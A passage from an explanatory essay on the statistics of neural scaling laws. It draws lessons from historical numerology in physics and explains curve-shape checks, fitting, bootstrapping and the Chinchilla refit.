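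The solar system looked special again only when Hayes and Tremaine allowed one empty place and up to three ignored planets, the exceptions that defenders of the rule had traditionally made. There were then 260 possible fits for each system. The real system fitted much better than random systems given the same exceptions, but Hayes and Tremaine attributed this to people having designed the exceptions around our own planets.

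Part of the rule seems to hold outside the solar system. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) reports that exponential spacing, with two adjustable constants per system, is the best simple description of planets around other stars. This supports the rule's general form, which is unsurprising given the argument from stability, but not Titius's own constants of 0.4, 0.3 and 2. The form and the constants of a scaling law likewise need separate support. The choice of comparison matters for scaling laws too, because any smooth curve through a set of steadily falling losses looks impressive when measured against random scatter.

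### Derivations that follow the data

The fine-structure constant, α, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force and has no units. In 1929 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington argued from pure theory that 1/α is exactly 136, the number of independent entries in a symmetric 16-by-16 table (16 × 17/2). Better measurements then came out closer to 137, and Eddington revised his argument to give 137. The accepted value of 1/α is now 137.035999177, about 1.7 million standard errors from 137.

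Unlike Lenz, Eddington had a derivation, but he could adjust it to give whichever number matched the measurements. A count of possible formulas should therefore include every result that such an argument could have reached. The match was also less remarkable than it looked, since about 7 percent of numbers lie within 0.036 of a whole number.

In 1931 the physicists Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler published a parody of this reasoning in the German journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*. They claimed to derive the temperature of absolute zero, −273 degrees Celsius, from the fine-structure constant, because 2 × 137 − 1 = 273. The result depends on Celsius putting zero at the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, absolute zero is about −460, and the formula fails.

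Units make many accidental matches possible. A year is π × 10^7 seconds to within half a percent, but only because of the length people chose for the second. The coefficients of scaling laws also depend on units. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter would be a different number if researchers counted text in characters, so it isn't meaningful that 20 is a round number. Exponents don't change with the units of data or compute, which makes them better candidates for an explanation.

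Good still thought Eddington's 136 might be fundamental, and used it in a formula of his own. The neutron is heavier than the proton by 0.1378 percent, and he noticed that this fraction is close to 136/720 times a slightly adjusted fine-structure constant. At the time, the formula agreed with measurement to within half a standard error. After an unusually careful attempt to allow for the choices he had made along the way, Good put the odds that the formula was correct at between 2 and 46 to 1. With the Particle Data Group's 2026 masses, the formula differs from measurement by about 15 standard errors. It is still accurate to one part in 220,000, so an approximate relation remains possible, but Good's odds for an exact one were far too generous.

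### Several coincidences can be one

The electric attraction between a proton and an electron is about 2 × 10^39 times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The radius of the observable universe, calculated from its rate of expansion, is about 5 × 10^40 times the classical radius of the electron. These numbers differ by a factor of about 20, but both are so large that in 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac thought their similarity was not a coincidence. He proposed that the two numbers are always roughly equal. The second number grows as the universe ages, so the first would have to grow too, and Dirac concluded that gravity is getting weaker.

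The proposal was testable, and later measurements found no weakening of gravity as large as the proposal required. Robert Dicke offered another explanation in 1961. Anyone who notices the match must live after stars have made heavy elements but before they have all burned out. The physics of stars ties that period to the same ratio of forces. The numbers would not match at other times, when observers could not exist.

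Long lists of such coincidences are also less impressive than they look. *The significance of numerical coincidences in nature* (2007) shows that nearly all the very large numbers in theories of stars and the universe are small powers of a single number, the strength of gravity between two protons or neutrons. Squaring a number near 10^39 gives one near 10^78, so the second large number adds no new evidence. Matches that share an ingredient should count once. Likewise, two scaling exponents from the same training runs should count once, and a compute exponent that researchers calculated from the parameter and data exponents should not count as an additional match.

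### A match that nobody can explain or refute

The electron, the muon and the tau are particles with the same electric charge but very different masses. In 1981 Yoshio Koide proposed that the sum of their masses, divided by the square of the sum of the square roots of their masses, is exactly 2/3. This ratio can range from 1/3, when all three masses are equal, to nearly 1, when one is much larger than the others, so 2/3 is halfway between the extremes. Current measurements give 0.666664, with an uncertainty of 0.000005.

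Koide's formula has done much better than Lenz's. Given the masses of the electron and the muon, it predicts a tau mass of 1776.97 MeV. When Koide proposed it, experiments favored about 1,784. Measurements in the 1990s gave 1,777, and the latest value is 1776.93 ± 0.09. If the ratio were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, it would come this close to a single chosen target about once in 65,000 tries. Someone who tried tens of thousands of combinations of formula and target could still expect to find such a match by chance, but that is a lot for one person to try with three masses.

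There are still reasons for doubt. Koide first derived the relation from a theory in which these particles have smaller parts, but experiments have ruled out that theory's other predictions. The formula also fits the masses measured at low energies, whereas physicists usually expect simple relations to hold at high energies and become less exact at low ones. Later explanations rely on hypothetical forces, and none is generally accepted.

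Attempts to extend the formula show how easily a search can find matches by chance. The charm, bottom and top quarks give a ratio of 0.6695, which is within 0.003 of 2/3. A single trio of particles would come this close by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the six known quarks form 20 trios, so the chance that at least one comes this close is roughly 16 percent. The quark match therefore deserves much less attention than the original, even though the formula is the same.

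### Balmer's lines

Hydrogen gives off light at particular wavelengths, which appear as bright lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four lines that physicists had measured best:

wavelength = h × m²/(m² − 4), with h = 3645.6 ångströms and m = 3, 4, 5 and 6

Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of 6562.08, 4860.8, 4340 and 4101.3 ångströms for four hydrogen lines, all within about one part in 40,000 of the measurements. Balmer had only one constant to adjust, but he had also searched for fractions that fit (9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8). With only four lines to match, a skeptic could have called the result numerology.

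But the formula also gave a wavelength for every larger m. Balmer reports in a follow-up paper, *Zweite Notiz über die Spectrallinien des Wasserstoffs*, that he had learned the astronomer William Huggins had seen more hydrogen lines in the light of white stars. These lines fitted the formula, apart from small differences that increased with m and reached 0.07 percent at m = 11. Five years later Hagenbach Bischoff, in *Balmer'sche Formel für Wasserstofflinien*, compared the formula with newer, more precise measurements and found strikingly good agreement. Better measurements helped to close the gap between Balmer's formula and the data, whereas they had widened the gap for Lenz's, in standard errors.

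Balmer suggested replacing the 4 (2²) in his formula with 3² or 4² to get further families of lines, and acknowledged that no known spectrum contained them. Physicists found the first such family in the infrared in 1908, but its wavelengths are 9/4 times as long as his formula gives if h stays the same. So a formula can be right for every line of one family, including lines its author had never seen, and still be wrong when extended to other families in the most natural way.

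When the formula appeared in 1885, investigators were bewildered about what mechanism could produce such lines, according to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics. Niels Bohr proposed one in 1913. In his model, an electron can occupy only certain orbits, and hydrogen emits light when its electron drops from one to another. Good points out that Bohr didn't predict Balmer's formula, because he already knew it and built the model to explain it. The explanation was convincing because Bohr could calculate Balmer's constant from the electron's mass, its charge and Planck's constant, all of which other physicists had measured in different kinds of experiments. His result was within about 6 percent of the measured value, as close as those experiments allowed.

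### When numerology deserves belief

Good credited numerology with starting several major theories, and he wanted to tell good numerology from bad. He suggested asking whether a formula agreed with the measurements when its author published it, whether it still does, and whether its accuracy has improved since. He also asked how many digits it gets right, how simple it is, how plausible it was beforehand, whether it is likely to survive future experiments, and whether it belongs to a family of similar formulas that also work.

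Good turned part of this into a score, which is a formula's number of correct digits minus its complexity, also measured in digits. To measure complexity, he ranked numbers and operations by how readily they occur in physics, so a 2 adds little and a 137 adds a lot. Lenz's formula has 4.7 correct digits and a complexity of 3.8, for a score of 0.9, and Good judged that it had been a better than even bet in 1951. It was the only one of seven formulas for the mass ratio with a positive score. The most accurate of the seven, by Frederick Parker-Rhodes, has 6.2 correct digits but a complexity of 11.0, so it scores −4.8.

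The ranking seems sensible, but the verdict on Lenz is too favorable. The calculation does not account for the possibility that no simple formula gives the mass ratio, and Good admitted that the calculation relied heavily on his own judgment.

Counting matching digits can also overstate a formula's accuracy. Good's own formula gives the ratio of the neutron's mass to the proton's as 1.0013784134, against a measured 1.001378416, but everyone knew in advance that the ratio was close to 1, so he recommended subtracting the 1 before counting digits. Scaling laws need the same correction. If a forecast of Chinchilla's loss were off by 0.02 nats, the error would be only 1 percent of the total loss but 8 percent of the part above the irreducible loss.

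A formula can be false as an exact statement and still reflect something real. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, which turned out to be wrong. But when Good looked at 49 atomic weights from 1960, 27 were within 0.1 of a whole number, while chance would produce about 10. The excess is far too large to dismiss as chance, and it arises because nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which weigh nearly the same. The count worked because Prout's hypothesis applies to every element, so nobody could choose which atomic weights to include.

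Good also thought that Eddington and Parker-Rhodes would have been far more convincing had they produced their explanations before they knew the measured values.

### Simple fractions and scaling exponents

It is easy to read too much into the exponents of scaling laws because they are small numbers with wide error margins. Someone might suspect that a parameter exponent of 0.34 is really 1/3, or that 0.28 is really 1/4.

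Suppose that an exponent is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and that a theorist would welcome 0, 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2. Suppose also that a match means agreement to within 0.045, which is stricter than the difference of 0.06 between Hoffmann's two exponents. The matching ranges around the five middle fractions overlap and cover everything from 0.122 to 0.445, a length of 0.323. The ranges just above 0 and just below 1/2 add 0.045 each. The total is 0.413 out of 0.5, so an exponent chosen at random would have about an 83 percent chance of matching one of the seven values.

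A tighter tolerance helps, but a longer list of fractions undoes much of the gain:

| Agreement required | Share matching one of the seven fractions | Share matching any fraction with a denominator up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 47% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 59% |
| 0.005 | 12% | 32% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 6% |

Hoffmann's 0.34 is 0.007 from 1/3. An exponent would fall that close to one of the seven fractions by chance about 16 percent of the time, so the resemblance is not worth explaining yet. Kaplan's exponents of 0.050, 0.076 and 0.095 all fall in the largest gap between the ranges around those fractions. But anyone who wanted a match could add 1/20, 1/13 and 1/10 to the list, and the fit would look excellent. A match to a fraction with a denominator of 10 or below would be persuasive only if researchers knew the exponent to about three decimal places.

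The match between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's estimates of irreducible loss is no stronger evidence of a genuine regularity. If plausible values run from 1 to 2.5 nats, Kaplan's uncertainty range of 1.5 to 1.9 covers 27 percent of that span.

The discount changes when a theory yields the fraction before anyone compares it with the data. If the theory predicts 1/3, as one theory of neural scaling does, then 1/4 and 2/5 would count as failures. Only values within 0.045 of 1/3 would match, and they make up 18 percent of the range, compared with 83 percent for the full list of fractions. A match would still be weak evidence because the tolerance is wide. A match within 0.005 would happen by chance 2 percent of the time. Three matches at the looser tolerance, with independent exponents and a separate derivation for each, would happen by chance about 0.6 percent of the time.

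A derivation's match with a measured exponent counts as evidence against coincidence only if its author could not have steered it toward the answer. Eddington's argument specified its answer in advance each time, but it was flexible enough to produce a different one. Bohr knew his target but still deserved credit, because other people's experiments had fixed his inputs. The theory must also specify which exponent it describes. The Chinchilla formula has a parameter exponent, a data exponent and a compute exponent, so a prediction of 1/3 that doesn't name one has three chances to succeed. If the three were independent, at least one would fall within 0.045 of 1/3 about 45 percent of the time.

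## Check that a power law is the right curve

An exponent means something only if the data follow a power law. The usual check is to plot loss against model size on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. A straight line is weak evidence, because many other curves look straight over a limited range. The check can also wrongly rule out a power law, because one that levels off at an irreducible loss bends on these axes.

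### A good line through the wrong curve

Suppose the loss of a family of models follows L = 1.7 + 400·N^(−0.34) exactly. These constants resemble Hoffmann's, with unlimited data. A researcher who doesn't know the formula trains models of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and measures losses of 2.46, 2.05 and 1.86. On logarithmic axes (base 10), a line through the first and last points has a slope of

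(log 1.859 − log 2.462) / (10 − 8) = −0.061

The researcher would report a parameter exponent of 0.061, less than a fifth of the true 0.34. The fit would not look alarming, because the best-fitting line through all three points has the same slope and accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the loss.

The trouble shows up in the forecasts. The last column below gives a third curve, which comes up again shortly.

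| Parameters | True loss | Line through the endpoints | Exponential with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 10^9 | 2.05 | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| 10^10 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 10^11 | 1.77 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| 10^12 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.86 |

The line drops below the floor of 1.7 at about 43 billion parameters. Above that size, it predicts losses that no model in the family can reach.

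The line's slope is too shallow because part of the loss, the floor of 1.7, does not shrink as models grow. At any point on the true curve, the slope on logarithmic axes is −0.34 × (L − 1.7)/L, which is the exponent times the share of the loss that a larger model could still remove. That share is 31 percent at 100 million parameters, giving a slope of −0.105, and 9 percent at 10 billion, giving −0.029. The line's slope of −0.061 is an average over this range. A second laboratory that fitted a line to larger models from the same family would therefore report a smaller exponent, and the two laboratories might conclude that the law had changed.

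The exponential in the last column has the form a + b·e^(−cN). It passes through all three measured points, as a curve with three adjustable constants usually can. The true formula also has three constants, so these three runs are not enough to distinguish the two, even though the true formula keeps falling and the exponential has already levelled off. A fourth run at 100 billion parameters would separate all three candidates.

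### False power laws in other sciences

Other sciences have had this problem for longer, mostly with frequency distributions, which describe how often values of different sizes occur, such as the populations of cities. A distribution follows a power law if the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−k) above some minimum. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late 1800s, people have tested for this by drawing a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line.

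Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested the method on 10,000 numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to the histogram gave an exponent of about 1.4, or 1.2 when the bins were wider for larger numbers. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 2.50. They also drew 100 numbers from each of three distributions, only one of them a power law, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

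Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent, along with the minimum value above which the power law holds.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one afresh, and count how often they stray further from their fits than the real data do. If this happens 10 percent of the time or less, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with rival distributions by asking which makes the data more probable. Accept that the data may not settle the matter.

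Clauset and colleagues applied it to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. Seven failed outright, including the sizes of earthquakes and wildfires and the number of links to websites. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but many were equally consistent with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the value. The tests ruled out the log-normal for only one of the 24. They found the power law truly convincing for a single data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

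### Which of these tests carry over

This record does not mean that most scaling laws are false too. A frequency distribution describes how often values occur in a sample. A scaling law is a regression on the results of experiments in which the researcher chooses a model's size and training data, trains the model, and measures its loss. The maximum-likelihood formula for a distribution's exponent therefore doesn't apply, and neither does the statistic that Clauset and colleagues used to measure the distance between two distributions.

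A closer comparison is the relation between an organism's body mass and its metabolic rate, which are also both measured quantities. It is one of the better-supported power laws in science, with data from bacteria to whales and a theory to explain it.

The logic of the second step does carry over. A researcher can create many artificial sets of runs by adding random errors to the fitted scaling law's predictions, with the errors as large as the differences between repeated training runs. They can then refit the curve to each set and check whether the real runs lie further from their curve than the artificial runs do from theirs. This requires knowing how much repeated runs differ, and few laboratories can afford to repeat their largest ones. Without that figure, a researcher can't tell whether a miss of 0.01 nats is noise or a sign of the wrong curve.

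The comparison with rival curves also applies to scaling laws, but some of these curves include others as special cases. A power law with a floor becomes a plain power law when E = 0, so its best fit to the same data can never be worse. The better fit supports a floor only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce or also appears in runs that the researcher left out of the fit. A log-normal distribution, which is often hard to distinguish from a power law, is a parabola on logarithmic axes. The matching test for a scaling law is to add a term in (log N)² and see whether the forecasts improve.

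Choosing a minimum is riskier. The smallest models often sit off the curve, and there can be good reasons to exclude them, but each choice of range gives a somewhat different law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that the fitted constants were sensitive to the range in nearly every case, and again in a refit of Hoffmann's data. Someone who picks the range after seeing the results can therefore partly choose the exponent.

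### The floor and the exponential in real data

The problem in the worked example also occurs in practice, though less severely. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models, which are openly released language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half and made the average squared error almost ten times as large. They warn that leaving it out can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

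They also compared power laws with the exponential curve from the table above. They trained small language models on ordinary text and on simpler artificial sequences, some of which came from random walks on graphs, and fitted both curves to the results. For data size, the exponential's squared error was 50 to 100 times the power law's. For model size, it was 5 to 100 times the power law's, with one exception.

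The average errors they list for individual experiments vary more than these ranges. In their three sets of experiments on ordinary text, the power law still always fits clearly better, with an average error about 9 to 15 times smaller for model size and 6 to 53 times smaller for data.

However, a power law can easily fit better than an exponential. An exponential has a characteristic size, and 86 percent of its total fall happens over a 30-fold increase in N, so it cannot follow a decline that continues gradually over several factors of ten. The result is good evidence that the loss has no single characteristic scale of this kind. It is much weaker evidence against curves that bend slowly, such as a parabola on logarithmic axes or a power law whose exponent drifts. Forecasters have to worry about these curves, which resemble the alternatives that Clauset and colleagues found so hard to exclude.

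### Curves that change their exponent

Sometimes one power law gives way to another. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, adapted a formula from astrophysics that allows for this:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × …

Here y is the loss or another measure of error, and x is whatever the researcher is increasing. The constant a is the floor. The exponent starts at c₀ and changes to c₀ + c₁ around x = d₁, the break, and f₁ sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor and has three constants. Each break adds a bracket with three more constants, so a curve with three breaks has twelve.

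A broken law can describe behavior that a plain power law cannot, such as double descent, in which error rises as a model grows and then falls again. But Caballero and colleagues concede that with enough breaks their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is almost no evidence for it. They therefore judged the formula by how well it predicted results at larger values of x, which they had left out of the fit.

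Their results for five language models show how much the floor and the breaks each help in forecasting the loss as training data grows. The figures are typical forecasting errors as a percentage of the loss.

| Parameters | Power law, no floor | Power law with floor | Broken law with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 billion | 1.71 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 453 million | 1.65 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 262 million | 1.55 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
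| 134 million | 1.43 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 17 million | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Adding the floor cuts the error by a factor of about 10 to 22. Adding breaks then cuts the error by a further factor of 1.7 at best, and makes the forecast worse for the smallest model. On this evidence, a power law with a floor is very nearly the right curve for loss against data, at least over the range that Caballero and colleagues tested.

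For task scores, by contrast, the broken law gave the best forecast in 69 percent of 72 image classification tests, and the power law with a floor did so in 4 percent. In one test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, adding breaks reduced the forecasting error from about 13 percent to 0.7 percent. But for one network on a smaller collection, Caltech101, it raised the error from roughly 13 to 21 percent. The extra constants improve a forecast when the real curve bends, but make it worse when they only fit noise.

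Predicting a break in advance is hard even with the broken law. Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers and averaged over 1,000 runs at each size of training set. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. A researcher with data only up to 300 examples would have had a good fit and no sign of the break. So a power law can pass every test of its form within the observed range and still fail at the next size up if a sharp break lies in between.

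### Size and data in one formula

A formula for model size and data together also has to say how the two interact. Hoffmann's is additive, because the penalty for limited data is the same at every model size. Going from Gopher's 300 billion tokens to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion removes 0.088 nats whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion. Kaplan's joint formula couples the two quantities:

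L = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β

In this formula, α is the parameter exponent, β is the data exponent, and N_c and D_c are constants. With the values from Kaplan's separate laws, the same increase in training text lowers the loss by 0.07 nats for a model with 100 billion parameters but by only 0.0007 for one with 100 million, because the small model is already close to the lowest loss its size allows.

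Neither is clearly right. The additive formula requires the data exponent to be the same for every model size, but when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data one model size at a time, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a few outliers. The separate fits had about a sixth of the additive formula's squared error, though they had many more constants to adjust. Barkeshli and colleagues call the additive formula theoretically unsupported and recommend replacing it with a small neural network that learns the loss from N and D. The network nearly halved the squared error on randomly chosen runs left out of the fit.

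That test favors the network, because runs chosen at random mostly fall between others that the network was trained on. Near the edges of the data its predictions became unreliable, and Barkeshli and colleagues had to trim them by hand. The network is therefore reasonable for estimating results within the range of the data, but poor for forecasting a model ten times larger. The choice between the network and the additive formula made little difference to how a compute budget should be divided. The network implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the additive formula gives 0.51.

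In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) ran the more relevant test, measuring error on held-out points beyond those used for fitting. On Hoffmann's data, the additive formula had a typical error of 1.7 percent, and a purely coupled formula that allows breaks had an error of 1.0 percent. A formula that combines the two approaches, with a floor, separate terms for size and data, and an interaction term, had an error of 0.4 percent. This supports the suggestion in *Skaling* that the additive formula leaves out an interaction. The full "unified" formula, which can also handle overfitting and badly chosen training settings, did only slightly better, and the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the comparison.

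Caballero and colleagues also prove that their unified formula and three simpler versions of it can all approximate any continuous curve over a limited range, given enough breaks. The complaint that enough constants will fit anything is therefore true of all four, but their forecasts differ widely. In three of eight comparisons on language models, the purely coupled version did worse than Hoffmann's simple formula. In one of those, its error was roughly 25 percent, compared with 5 percent for Hoffmann's. The versions differ in the structure they impose, such as a floor or a limit set by the scarcer resource, and forecasts can test that structure even though fits cannot.

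Researchers still need a rule for choosing the number of breaks, or they could keep adding them until the answer looked right. Caballero and colleagues set aside the larger runs within the fitting data, choose the number of breaks that best predicts those runs, and only then forecast the held-out points. This safeguard is sound as long as nobody adjusts the formula after seeing the score on the held-out points.

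### Checking a new formula

Four checks cover most of what can go wrong with the shape of a proposed scaling law.

1. Count the range in decades, or factors of ten, on both axes. A common rule of thumb asks for a straight line over at least two decades on each. Hoffmann's models cover 2.4 decades of size, but at an exponent of 0.34 the penalty for limited size falls only 6-fold over that range, which is 0.8 of a decade. Two full decades would take models that differ in size by a factor of about 760,000. Scaling laws for loss can hardly ever meet the rule, so they depend on precise measurements and a good choice of rivals.

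2. Fit several rivals to the same runs, with the largest runs held back. A useful set is a power law with and without a floor, an exponential with a floor, a curve with an added (log N)² term, and a power law with one break. There should be comfortably more runs than constants. If two curves forecast the held-back runs equally well, report both forecasts for the new model, because they may differ greatly at larger sizes.

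3. Plot the residuals, meaning the measured losses minus the fitted ones, in order of size. If the curve is right, their signs should look random. In the worked example, the best straight line leaves residuals of +1.5, −2.9 and +1.5 percent. Each is small, but high at both ends and low in the middle is what a missed bend looks like. Three points would prove little by themselves, whereas the same pattern across ten or more would be hard to dismiss.

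4. Estimate the floor together with the exponent, then subtract it and plot what remains on logarithmic axes. The result should now be straight. If the floor is too low the plot flattens toward the right, and if it is too high the plot steepens. The exponent is very sensitive to this choice. In the worked example, a floor of 1.6 instead of 1.7 changes the average slope from 0.34 to 0.26, and a floor of 1.8 changes it to 0.52.

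## Check how tightly the data fix the exponent

Even with the right curve, a researcher has to estimate its constants from a limited number of training runs. Other runs, or another way of fitting the same ones, would have given somewhat different values. Unless we know how much the values could vary, we can't tell whether two exponents really disagree or how far off a forecast might be. The best-documented example is the Chinchilla formula, which a later team refitted, finding that the published data exponent was too low by about 0.08.

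### How the usual fit works

The standard method comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. For each run, the researcher subtracts the logarithm of the measured loss from the logarithm of the predicted loss. This residual is roughly the fractional error, so predicting 2.02 for a loss of 2.00 counts the same as predicting 4.04 for a loss of 4.00.

A rule then turns each residual z into a penalty. Squaring z, the traditional choice, lets one failed run pull the whole curve toward itself. The recipe uses the Huber loss instead, which squares small residuals and grows only in proportion to large ones:

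penalty = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ, with δ = 0.001

The fit penalizes a miss of 1 percent 19 times as heavily as a miss of 0.1 percent, whereas squared error would penalize it 100 times as heavily. For a run 70 percent above the curve, the penalty is about 1,100 times that of a 0.1 percent miss, compared with about 280,000 times under squared error.

The best constants are those with the lowest total penalty. No formula gives them directly, so an algorithm called L-BFGS starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts all five constants to lower the total, stopping when further steps make almost no difference. Different guesses can lead to different answers, because the search can stop at constants that are better than nearby values but not the best overall. The recipe therefore runs the search from 4,500 starting combinations, using five values for each exponent and for the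 floor and six for each coefficient, and keeps the best result.

The last step is the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty without any new training. From 240 runs, a program draws 240 at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. It refits the curve to this sample, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The spread of the resulting exponents approximates how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated all the experiments. The bootstrap doesn't account for the formula being wrong, and it works only if the program finds the best constants afresh for every sample.

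### The Chinchilla refit

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish a table of their runs' losses, so in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, recovered many of them from a chart with one dot per run. Each dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, which together determine the number of tokens, and the dot's color gives the loss. The color scale has 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01 nats.

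They recovered 245 runs and set aside the five with the fewest tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70 percent higher than models with similar compute, for no clear reason. Then they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the other 240:

| Constant | Published | Before rounding | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| Parameter coefficient, A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
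| Parameter exponent, α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| Data coefficient, B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The parameter exponent hardly changed, but the data exponent and the irreducible loss each changed by about four standard errors, far more than chance would explain.

The change in B looks the most alarming, but it matters least. B is the data penalty for a model trained on a single token, while Hoffmann's runs used between 5 billion and 500 billion. Estimating it means extending the curve across almost ten factors of ten. If the data exponent rises, B has to rise with it to keep the curve passing through the runs, and the irreducible loss shifts too. As a result, two very different sets of constants can give almost the same losses where there are data. For a model of unlimited size, so that only the floor and the data penalty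 remain, they give:

| Training tokens | Hoffmann's constants before rounding | Refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 | 0.001 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 | 0.019 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.836 | 1.892 | 0.057 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

Two mistakes account for the published values. The simpler one, rounding, explains most of the visible mismatch between the published formula and the runs. Comments in the source file of Hoffmann's paper give the unrounded constants, including a data exponent of 0.2849. Printing it as 0.28 raises the data penalty at 100 billion tokens by 13 percent, or 0.04 nats. That increase is about 70 percent of the loss gap the published formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

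The other mistake was in the optimization, as Hoffmann's co-author Sebastian Borgeaud confirmed after the first version of the refit appeared. The team's code averaged the penalties over all runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't change which constants are best, but it divides every improvement by the number of runs. L-BFGS stops when improvements become small enough, so it stopped before reaching the best constants.

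Early stopping also made the bootstrap unreliable, because the constants barely moved from their starting values in each refit. The best model size grows as compute raised to the power β/(α+β), the allocation exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent, which excludes 0.456, the value that follows from their own unrounded exponents.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 for the allocation exponent. That makes an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the one Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would take 2,500 times as many runs. The refit used 240 runs, so this would take 600,000, and Hoffmann and colleagues likely had fewer than 500.

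### A second reading of the same runs

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, also found a wide interval without reading colors, so imprecise color reading does not explain the width. They decoded 115 markers from a chart in Hoffmann's paper in which a marker's height gives the loss. The chart is saved as vector graphics, which store each marker's coordinates as numbers that software can read directly. When they refitted the formula, their interval for the allocation exponent was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001 or so, and their central estimate was about 0.50.

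They also found that the narrow interval can arise innocently, from the common shortcut of starting every bootstrap refit from the finished fit instead of from scratch. The shortcut would do little harm if the program always went on to find the best constants for each sample, so this explanation fits well with Borgeaud's account of a program that stopped too soon. Similarly, in *(Mis)Fitting*, when Li and colleagues started from Hoffmann's published constants, their fit to Besiroglu's data was nearly identical to the published one, even though a search from the full grid found a lower total penalty.

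Both teams worked from DeepMind's training runs. Their agreement is good evidence of how precisely those runs determine the exponent, but it doesn't indicate whether another laboratory's runs would give the same exponent.

### What survived the correction

The refit still supports the advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate. It gives an allocation exponent of 0.513, less than one standard error from the 0.5 that equal growth implies. Hoffmann and colleagues had used two other methods besides the faulty fit, and both indicated roughly equal growth. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which for Chinchilla's compute budget means a model of 37 billion parameters. The refit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used.

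The refit also implies that the ratio should fall by about 6 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the original fit implied a rise of about a quarter. One standard error either way on the refit's estimate ranges from a 13 percent fall to a 3 percent rise, so the data are consistent with a constant ratio but not precise enough to establish one.

This result depends partly on leaving out the five odd runs. Including them raises the data exponent to 0.452, with a standard error of 0.054, and leaves the parameter exponent at 0.345. Those two values give an allocation exponent of 0.57 (the paper prints 0.512, which doesn't follow from them). Five runs out of 245 can therefore move the data exponent by more than four times its standard error in the main fit. A reasonable case for excluding them is that nobody would choose to train a large model on less than half a token per parameter,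 but a bootstrap of the remaining 240 runs can't account for the effect of excluding them.

Small uncertainties in the exponents matter more the further the fit is extrapolated. For a budget of 10^26 operations, Besiroglu and colleagues find that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter are consistent with their fit, which means a model could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters. The loss changes slowly near the best ratio, so choosing the wrong one matters much less than this range suggests. If the fit's central values are right, the best ratio at that budget is about 16. A developer who chose 40 would need about 8 percent more compute to reach the same loss, and one who chose 4 would need about 19 percent more.

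The corrections are a bigger problem for attempts to explain the constants themselves. The published data exponent of 0.28 came from an optimizer that stopped too early, so a theorist who had derived 1/4 to match it would have been explaining an error. Hoffmann's estimate of irreducible loss has also changed from 1.69 to 1.82, which moves it further from Kaplan's. Even the corrected exponents have standard errors of 0.02, which are too large for a match with a simple fraction to mean much.

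### Different constants that fit equally well

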